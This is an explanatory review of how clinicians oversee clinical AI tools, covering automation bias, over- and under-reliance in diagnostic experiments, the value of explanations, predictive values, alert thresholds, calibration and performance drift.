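# Clinician competence in overseeing AI tools: standards, assessment and evidence

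## What does it mean for a clinician to oversee an AI tool?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that has learned patterns from medical images, health records or text and applies them to patient care. Some tools mark suspicious spots on an X-ray, while others estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, answer a doctor's question, or write up a consultation. The output of most tools still goes through a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other health professional) before it affects the patient. Overseeing a tool means deciding whether to use it, checking its output, accepting or rejecting that output, and reporting faults.

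Overseeing AI is new work for many clinicians. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of responding US physicians named at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. The survey closed in early February, and use has probably grown since. In *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, Vaidya (2026) reported in November that more than half of physicians use AI daily, according to a survey by Doximity, which supplies AI tools to doctors and has an interest in the result.

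Usage logs also support this. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied how about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text. OpenEvidence's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*.

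### Kinds of tool, and what there is to check

When an AI tool that reads medical images marks a spot on an X-ray, scan or photograph, a trained clinician can check that spot in the original image on the same screen. The 2026 review *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes the usual arrangement, in which the radiologist reviews and edits the AI output before it enters the patient's record and stays responsible for the final reading.

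A risk score estimates the chance of a future event, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), from data in the electronic record, and it may trigger an alert above some threshold. A clinician cannot confirm a 23% risk by looking at the patient, but can check whether the data behind the score are current, whether the score fits this patient, and whether the action it prompts would help. Even hindsight is unreliable, because an alert that leads to good treatment may prevent the event it predicted. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that a useful tool can then look inaccurate.

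LLMs give advice in fluent prose, sometimes with references. To check it, the clinician asks whether the question included the facts that matter, whether the cited sources support the answer, and whether the answer suits this patient. How well they can do this depends largely on what they already know. In the OpenEvidence data, 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, and users often asked about areas outside their own specialty. This is a little worrying, because those are the areas where they are least equipped to spot a wrong answer.

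An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician checks the draft against their memory of the consultation, which fades by the end of a busy clinic. Omissions are harder to catch than invented statements because nothing in the draft prompts the clinician to remember what is missing. AI summaries of long charts are even harder to check, because a full check means reading the whole chart, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

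With the last kind of tool, a person reviews what the tool has done after it acts. Poursoltan and colleagues call this "human-on-the-loop", in contrast to "human-in-the-loop", where a person decides before the tool acts. Their examples include a conversational system that telephones patients and passes selected calls to staff. A programme in Utah already lets AI models refill prescriptions. Staff who supervise such a system see only some of its work, so they have to check how it selects the cases it passes on and whether they learn of errors in time to correct them. According to another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the choice of arrangement should depend on clinical risk: an audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, while diagnosis and treatment need control beforehand. Poursoltan and colleagues add that more automation is not necessarily the goal,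 and that review before action may always be the right arrangement for many uses.

### Three stages of oversight: a nodule on a chest X-ray

A lung nodule is a small spot on the lung, usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. In December 2023 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared qXR-LN, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai that marks suspected nodules on chest X-rays (FDA, 2023). The clearance documents are detailed enough to show what a doctor using the program must do to oversee it.

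**Before use**, somebody has to establish what the tool is for. The manufacturer specifies it for nodules of 6 to 30 mm on frontal digital X-rays, in adults whose nodules would be incidental findings. The intended users are radiologists, emergency physicians and lung specialists who regularly read chest X-rays. The program serves as a second reader, after the physician, and is not offered for ruling nodules out. A doctor can exceed any of these limits without noticing, for instance by using the tool on a child's X-ray, a side view or a 40 mm mass.

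Qure.ai tested the program on X-rays from 40 US sites, with five board-certified readers supplying the reference answer. The program flagged 93.8% of the X-rays that had a nodule (its sensitivity) and did not flag 81.1% of those that had none (its specificity). The share of flags that are correct depends on how common nodules are among the patients. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a nodule, and the test figures hold. The program flags about 19 of the 20, and also about 185 of the 980 clear X-rays, so roughly one flag in eleven is correct. If 300 of the 1,000 had a nodule, about two flags in three would be correct. The reference answer counted only nodules visible on the X-ray, so the 93.8% leaves out any that only a CT scan would show.

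Clearance does not establish that a tool suits a particular clinic. The FDA cleared qXR-LN for incidental nodules, as substantially equivalent to an earlier Samsung program. NICE, which advises the health service in England, wants more research on 13 products, including Qure.ai's qXR, in adults whom primary care has referred with suspected lung cancer. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reported that sensitivity, specificity and false-positive rates varied substantially among seven commercial tools tested on more than 5,000 primary-care X-rays from one UK centre. A hospital can learn how a tool performs locally through what Poursoltan and colleagues call silent deployment, in which the tool runs in the background without showing clinicians its output, and analysts compare that output with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

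**At the moment of decision**, oversight passes to the individual clinician. Say an emergency doctor orders a chest X-ray for a 60-year-old who has fallen and may have broken a rib. The doctor reads the image unaided, then switches on the program's marks, which show possible nodules. Qure.ai tested the program in that order, which gives the doctor an independent opinion to compare with the marks. In the test, readers' score for detecting and locating nodules rose from 0.73 without the marks to 0.81 with them, where 1 is perfect.

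If the program marks a 9 mm spot that the doctor passed over, the doctor looks at the image again. The spot may be a nipple shadow or a blood vessel seen end-on, or an old X-ray may show it unchanged for years. The doctor then dismisses the mark or arranges a CT scan, and records the decision and the reason for it. The opposite case, in which the doctor sees a nodule that the program did not mark, is perhaps easier to get wrong. The doctor's finding stands. The program missed about one nodule in six in testing, so a missing mark is weak evidence against a nodule that a trained reader can see.

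**Afterwards**, somebody finds out what the CT scan showed and whether the program was right. A single false mark means little, but a run of them, or a missed nodule of a size the program should catch, is a reason to report a fault to the hospital or the manufacturer. Even if the software stays the same, its performance can change because the patients, the X-ray machines or the way staff record data have changed. Manufacturers also change the software, so a doctor may be supervising a different version from the one whose behaviour they learned. Qure.ai's newer chest X-ray product, qXR-Detect, comes with a pre-agreed plan for altering the algorithm, according to AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*.

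When a tool and a clinician disagree, the clinician may be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI models that extracted hospital quality measures from records, in which nearly half of the discrepancies between the models and the human reviewers were human errors. A review after the fact is useful only if somebody determines whether the tool or the clinician was wrong.

No single doctor can do all of this, and the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides the work among three groups. Developers define the intended use, document the limits and validate updates. Healthcare organisations buy the tool, evaluate it locally, monitor it and train staff. Clinicians interpret the output for each patient. According to the review, the clinician's part is meaningful only if they understand the tool's purpose and typical failures, have access to the underlying clinical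 information, have enough time and authority to reject the output, and can carry on safely when the system is down. Training can provide the understanding, but time, authority and access depend mostly on the employer.

### Competence, competencies and Miller's pyramid

Competence is a person's overall ability to do this work safely. A competency is a specific part of that ability that a profession explicitly expects, such as judging whether a tool suits a patient. Educators commonly sort competencies into knowledge, skills and attitudes. A doctor using the nodule program needs to know that it is not for ruling out disease, have the skill to tell a nodule from a vessel, and be willing both to overrule the program's marks and to admit when it has caught something the doctor missed. AI literacy, a general understanding of what AI systems do and where they fail, is narrower than competence and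 belongs mostly under knowledge.

Researchers were slow to study how well clinicians use AI tools. In *Considering Clinician Competencies for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools*, Garvey, Thomas Craig and colleagues (2022) screened 3,476 records for US studies from 2009 to 2020. Many of the studies measured the AI's performance, but four measured the performance of the clinicians who used it, and only one of those four mentioned training.

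Competency-based education starts from such stated abilities and asks trainees to demonstrate them, whereas older programmes relied more on time served. *AI Competency* (Tsuei, 2026) describes four steps: educators list the competencies, design training around them, choose how to assess them, and set the pass level. According to Tsuei, most work on AI has stayed at the first step. Tsuei also repeats a long-standing criticism of this approach, that assessors drift towards whatever is easy to measure. A trainee might pass every item on a checklist without understanding that a tool's performance can decline over time, and so keep relying on it as before.

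In 1990 the American medical educator George Miller proposed a four-level ranking of assessments, known as Miller's pyramid, which medical schools still use. At the lowest level, a doctor *knows* the size range of the nodule program and can state it in a written test. At the second, the doctor *knows how* to use the program and can work out on paper what to do about a mark in a described case. At the third, the doctor *shows how* by reading X-rays with the program while an examiner watches. At the top, the doctor *does*, using the program properly on a busy, ordinary shift with nobody watching. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. In an examination, a doctor may read the image before switching on the program's marks, but the same doctor may well skip that step on a night shift.

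The available figures on training count who was taught, not what they learned, so they do not measure even the base of the pyramid. In the American Medical Association survey, 27% of physicians reported no AI training from any source. Of the rest, only 11% reported "a lot" (about 8% of all respondents), and 92% of respondents wanted more training. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Artificial Intelligence Curricula in U.S. and Canadian Medical Schools* (2025) reports that the share of responding schools with AI somewhere in the curriculum rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% (140 of 182) in 2024. AI was part of the required curriculum at 107 of those 140 schools. Required teaching more often covered basic concepts and ethics (close to 60 schools each) than AI in the delivery of care (41 schools). Only 30% of schools gave students secure access to an AI tool for learning, so many students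 presumably hear about oversight without practising it.

### Reliance and trust

Competent oversight ultimately means knowing when to rely on the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence, including one's own judgement. Confirmation bias can occur alongside it. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 compliance guide for healthcare facilities, describes clinicians who favour the AI's conclusion when it matches their first impression and dismiss it when it does not.

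Both biases are tendencies in a person, while over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happens in a given case. A doctor who orders a CT scan for a nipple shadow because the program marked it is over-relying, which means accepting wrong advice. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, such as when a doctor dismisses the program's mark on a real nodule and sends the patient home. Either can happen without bias, because some images would mislead even a careful reader.

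Calibrated trust means relying on a tool according to how likely it is to be right in the case at hand. For example, a doctor might give the tool's mark considerable weight on a clear image from the kind of patient the manufacturer tested it on, and much less on a blurred image crossed by tubes and wires.

Hospitals cannot measure calibration by how often clinicians agree with a tool. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that close agreement with a risk score may reflect good judgement or over-reliance, and that a draft may be lightly edited because the tool is accurate or because the clinician read it inattentively. Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases and two doctors each reject its advice five times. One rejects the five wrong outputs and makes no errors, while the other rejects five correct outputs, accepts the five wrong ones, and makes ten errors. Both doctors agree with the tool 95%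 of the time, so a hospital can tell them apart only if it knows the correct answers.

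## What goes wrong when clinicians check AI advice?

In routine care, a hospital often learns late or never whether an AI tool was right. Researchers avoid this problem by testing clinicians on cases with known answers. Some also decide which cases the tool will get wrong, so they can count how often clinicians accept bad advice and reject good advice. Most of the experiments below tested health professionals and students who were not chosen for their training in AI.

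### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

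| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was correct but a large one when it was wrong. Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of those mammograms right. They had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send healthy women for more tests.

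A simulated tool lets researchers give every reader the same errors, so the experiment is good evidence that radiologists are susceptible, but it is poor evidence of how much harm a real tool would do. The system was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases (30%). If the very experienced readers' percentages held for a tool that was wrong in 5% of cases, they would rate about 80% of mammograms correctly, against 71% at the experiment's error rate. Those percentages might not hold, because readers have reason to be suspicious when a tool is wrong in every third or fourth case and may stop looking for errors when it is wrong in one in a hundred. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so there is no way to tell how many of the 12 they would have misjudged unaided.

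Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, dealt with both weaknesses by using a commercial program and an unaided first reading. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the program, then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47).

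The program's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms that it wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. When the program displayed three false marks, only two readers did. The marks had low suspicion scores, between 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. Readers can inspect a false mark and dismiss it, but nothing prompts them to look again when the program overlooks a finding, as with the lung nodule.

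The test set was deliberately hard (the program missed 14 of its 40 cancers), and all ten readers worked in the same order. Results look better with cases on which the software makes fewer errors. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms in which AI support improved cancer detection and readers spent more time on the regions that contained lesions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the largest test, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women called MASAI. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. AI support can therefore improve a screening programme overall even if readers become worse at catching the cancers that the software misses.

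The pattern extends beyond radiology. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). They first worked alone and then made 1,338 decisions with AI recommendations, some of them wrong. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with correct advice as with wrong advice. A clinician who is right half the time with wrong advice would therefore be right about 91% of the time with correct advice. The effects of correct and wrong advice roughly offset each other, and the overall effect of the AI was unclear.

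Whether the advice was right mattered more than anything about the clinicians. High performance in the unaided round multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.4, and longer work experience by 1.9. Trust in AI had no significant effect. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, examined only agreement with wrong advice, among 210 participants in the same kind of wound task. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers had not warned participants that they could be. Participants with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for those without it. This training has no obvious connection to AI, so ordinary clinical knowledge seems to be a large part of what protects people from accepting wrong advice. Participants who thought the system more useful agreed with its errors more often.

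Counting how often clinicians agree with wrong advice can overstate its influence, because they make some of the same mistakes without any advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear conditions from images, first without advice and then with made-up AI suggestions. In the second round, accuracy was lower on the three images with wrong suggestions than on the 18 with right ones, but it had also been lower on those three in the first round.

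*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, which served as a baseline, the assistant ran in the background, hidden from the doctor.

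When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the doctor could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Much of what looks like over-reliance was therefore coincidence, with the same misleading symptoms leading the doctor and the software to the same error. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37). This is a warning sign of over-reliance, but 98 consultations are too few to prove it. The matches with hidden advice also suggest that experiments exaggerate over-reliance when they have no comparison with doctors working unaided.

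Reading the case before seeing the AI's advice may be a weaker safeguard than one would hope. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists at one centre read 200 mammograms. The researchers had secretly altered the AI's output in 30% of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of cases when it came first and in 34% when it came after their own reading.

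It is also unclear how much of this problem is specific to AI. In the experiments in *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human colleague. Physicians may tend to accept advice in general, in which case AI matters mainly because it gives them much more advice.

### Rejecting or wasting correct advice

Studies that plant errors in AI advice draw attention to over-reliance, but under-reliance can cause more mistakes when a tool is usually right. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases. A clinician who accepts half of its wrong advice and rejects a tenth of its correct advice makes five mistakes from over-reliance and nine from under-reliance.

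Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, found this imbalance in practice. Their 125 participants, who included radiologists, other physicians and trainees from ten countries, looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction plus annotations on the image. Rejecting correct advice harmed diagnosis more than accepting wrong advice did, and it was associated with high uncertainty, so clinicians who are unsure may not rely on the tool for help.

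*Calibrating Reliance* brings together simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart tracings and endoscopy. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and ignoring useful advice was both more common and more damaging than following bad advice. Answering first may have contributed, since participants then had to change their minds to benefit from the advice.

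*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes the mistake more exactly. In an experiment with professional radiologists, AI predictions did not improve performance on average, although contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. A radiologist and a program analysing the same image can both mistake the same shadow for disease, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. As a result, a radiologist can hold too firmly to their own judgment when the program disagrees and become too confident when it agrees.

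Under-reliance is harder to identify with large language models, because the clinician has to ask for advice before accepting or rejecting it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that made this problem prominent. In late 2023, the trial gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half had only the usual resources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

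The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These results cannot establish that the physicians ignored good advice. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas the physicians typed their own questions, and 14 of the 50 had used the product once or never. Some may therefore never have received the answer that would have helped them. The scoring also rewarded complete lists of supporting and opposing findings, which a language model produces more readily than a physician with an hour for six cases.

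Later trials have found more benefit when doctors work with AI. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a subsequent randomised trial that found a modest improvement in patient-care tasks, and newer work that links larger gains to training in AI or to a structured way of working with the model. In their own experiment, run in spring 2025, doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per patient. After adjustment, the list included the correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. The unassisted doctors in Spain had no reference works at all, so this result conflicts with that of Goh and colleagues less than it seems to. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

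The gain was smaller, and could have been due to chance, when only the doctor's first choice counted (57% against 48%). The assistant seems to have been better at getting the right diagnosis onto the list than at ranking it first. That is still useful in general practice, because the list determines which tests the patient has next.

In a smaller study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease before and after seeing a model's suggestions. Their scores rose, and the gap between the specialists and the other physicians disappeared. However, some of the improvement may have come from attempting the same cases a second time.

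Clinicians using a model still do not reliably perform as well as the model alone. The Spanish doctors did about as well with the assistant as the assistant did alone, and the experiment showed no sign that the two together did better than either alone. The trial in Spain used GPT-4o, from 2024, and the trial in the United States used GPT-4, from 2023. Newer models are right more often, so ignoring their advice is more likely to be a mistake.

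### Do explanations solve the problem?

Seeing why a tool reached its conclusion might help clinicians accept sound advice and reject the rest. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using deliberately biased models. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part. Each judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, deciding whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw only the AI's predictions, while the rest also saw image-based explanations, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model.

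Predictions from a standard model, together with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported that predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by about 11 points, or about nine when explanations were added. The explanations showed evidence of the bias, but clinicians mostly could not use it.

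Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy.

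The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The 12.2-point figure compares advice plus reasoning with no advice, in a set of cases where GPT-4's reasoning led to the right diagnosis 80% of the time. Jabbour and colleagues' nine-point figure covers only the biased predictions. When the advice was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it in 30% of cases, about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis (25% to 31%). Those who saw the list followed wrong advice far more often (63% to 80%), perhaps because five named options look like a complete set. The reasoning was therefore safer than the list, but radiologists who saw it were no better at catching errors than those who saw no explanation.

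Other figures from the same experiment also make it doubtful that the radiologists were checking the logic. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they accepted it 91% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94% if it was flawed. GPT-4's diagnoses were also slightly more accurate in the reasoning format (80% correct) than in the bare format (75%). Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this and still found an advantage for the reasoning format. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. They note that this excludes many of the cases where support could make a difference.

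The experiments also differed in their explanations, participants and model errors. A highlighted region shows where a model found its evidence but not why that region mattered, whereas written reasoning contains claims that a specialist can check against the image and their own knowledge. Spitzer and colleagues' participants were radiologists reading radiology cases, while hospital generalists may not know which parts of a chest image should matter. GPT-4 made its own mistakes, which varied from case to case, while Jabbour and colleagues' models were systematically wrong.

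Image explanations sometimes do work, and the reader's expertise may be the reason. In the mammography experiment with secretly altered advice, they roughly halved the rate at which the six breast radiologists followed the altered advice, to about 17%. However, the experiment had only those six readers, all at one hospital, and other specialists have gained less from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and highlighting added less than one further point, which was not significant.

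Explanations have worked better against under-reliance. In Gaube and colleagues' head CT experiment, annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding. An explanation that makes advice more convincing is useful when the advice is right, and some studies have tested only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is one example, so its accuracy result cannot show that explanations help people spot errors.

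### Experience and workload

Wrong advice generally misleads less experienced clinicians the most. Of the breast radiologists, the least experienced followed altered advice most often. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points across all participants but by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by about 13 points in both groups.

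Less able clinicians may also have the most to gain. The Spanish doctors who did worst without the assistant improved by about 35 points with it, while the best did not improve. On the easiest cases, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant than without it. Both contrasts are probably smaller than they appear, because Cusacovich and colleagues sorted the doctors and the cases by their unassisted results, and a doctor who had bad luck in those would appear to improve anyway. Goh and colleagues found no clear difference between residents, who are still in training, and senior physicians. If a hospital restricts a tool to its most experienced staff, it takes the tool away from the people it may help most.

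Years in practice also predict only roughly who will catch an error. The wound studies suggest that skill at the particular task matters, and a consultant may have little of it when a question falls outside their specialty. General training in AI does not guarantee that clinicians will catch errors either. In one trial included in Sánchez's review, wrong advice misled physicians who had received such training.

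Much less is known about workload. Checking takes time, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people defer to a tool more as its output becomes harder to verify. Using a tool can also add to the work. The NHS readers took a median of 34 seconds over a mammogram with four or more AI marks, compared with 25 seconds for one with none, and consultations in the Spanish experiment took 11% longer with the assistant.

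Few of these experiments put clinicians under realistic pressure. Kücking and colleagues removed workload and time pressure from the wound task to isolate the clinicians' traits. Cusacovich and colleagues compared doctors who had completed more consultations in the previous two hours with those who had completed fewer. The assistant seemed to help less after a busy spell, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The doctors were also working from home and had been told to find a quiet room.

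## What does a clinician need to know?

Clinicians often cannot tell whether a single piece of AI advice is wrong, but they can know beforehand how often the tool errs, in which patients and in which direction. This is worth teaching if it changes what they do next, such as whether they examine the patient again, order a test or carry on as planned.

### What an alert is worth

A tool's sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Researchers can calculate these only when they already know who has the condition. A clinician who sees an alert is still trying to find out whether the patient has it, so they need the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. As with the lung nodule program, this value depends heavily on the condition's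 prevalence (how common it is among the patients).

Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients.

| | 2% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 20 | 200 |
| True alarms | 18 | 180 |
| Missed patients | 2 | 20 |
| Patients without the condition | 980 | 800 |
| False alarms | 98 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 18 of 116 (15.5%) | 180 of 260 (69.2%) |

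With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p*, the positive predictive value is *Se* × *p* divided by (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)). The same tool gives mostly false alarms on a general ward and mostly true ones in a unit full of very sick patients. A quick bedside check is the sensible response to an alarm on the ward, but in the unit it may be reasonable to start treatment while the tests are running. The absence of an alarm is less reassuring where prevalence is higher. About 0.2% of unflagged patients have the condition at 2% prevalence, compared with 2.7% at 20% prevalence.

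Real alerts are often closer to the first column. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that used the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, which sells electronic record software. For each site, the researchers used the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, and only 13% to 26% of the patients above it had sepsis. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the patients analysed had sepsis, as did about 2% of those without an alert. The absence of an alert there is therefore weaker evidence against sepsis than the negative predictive value of 98% suggests.

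Predictive value also depends on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual predictions. Epic's model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model at three hospitals around Boston. Counting each hospital stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. The higher figure is probably closer to what a nurse answering alerts through the night experiences.

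A good screening tool can have a low predictive value, because screening for anything uncommon produces many false alarms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a study of 463,094 women in Germany, found that 17.9% of the women whom radiologists recalled with AI support had cancer, compared with 14.9% of those recalled without it.

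### Thresholds and calibration

Most of these tools calculate a score, and somebody sets the threshold at which it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which is a clinical question. For *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 experts in Korea from medicine, dentistry and the AI industry. One, an executive at a cancer diagnostics company, said that breast screening should favour sensitivity even if that means more false positives, but that the same choice for chest X-rays could disrupt the department's work.

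The same score can also mean different things in different hospitals. Epic's model caught 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, after each site had adjusted the model to its own past patients. A score of 30 is well above that threshold in Michigan but below it at Emory, so a doctor who changes jobs has to relearn what counts as a high score.

Studies often lead with a different number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures how well a tool ranks patients, but not how it performs at a particular threshold. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) points out that clinical use also requires knowing the sensitivity and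 predictive value at the threshold that triggers the alert.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated tool gives 100 patients a 30% risk, about 30 of them should have the outcome. A tool can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every risk that a well-calibrated tool displays would not change the ranking or the AUC, but patients with a true risk of 30% would appear to have a risk of 15%. A doctor who starts treatment at 20% would then leave them untreated. Calibration matters most when a clinician compares a risk with a treatment threshold or tells a patient the number.

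Some risk scores are not probabilities. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means higher risk, but Tuttle and colleagues note that it is not an absolute probability. A doctor should not tell a family that a score of 40 means a 40% chance of sepsis.

Staff also need to know whether their hospital mutes repeat alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms were muting later alerts in patients who were about to develop sepsis. If a patient had an alert at six o'clock, staff may therefore be unable to infer anything from the absence of another at ten.

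### Why performance falls in a new place or over time

When patients, machines or record-keeping no longer match those a tool learned from, its performance can fall. Researchers call a decline over time drift.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system in the NHS. Many of the researchers work for Google. They set the system's threshold using data from 2016, then ran the system in the background at 12 London screening sites in 2023. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers made the threshold stricter, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10% over the following weeks.

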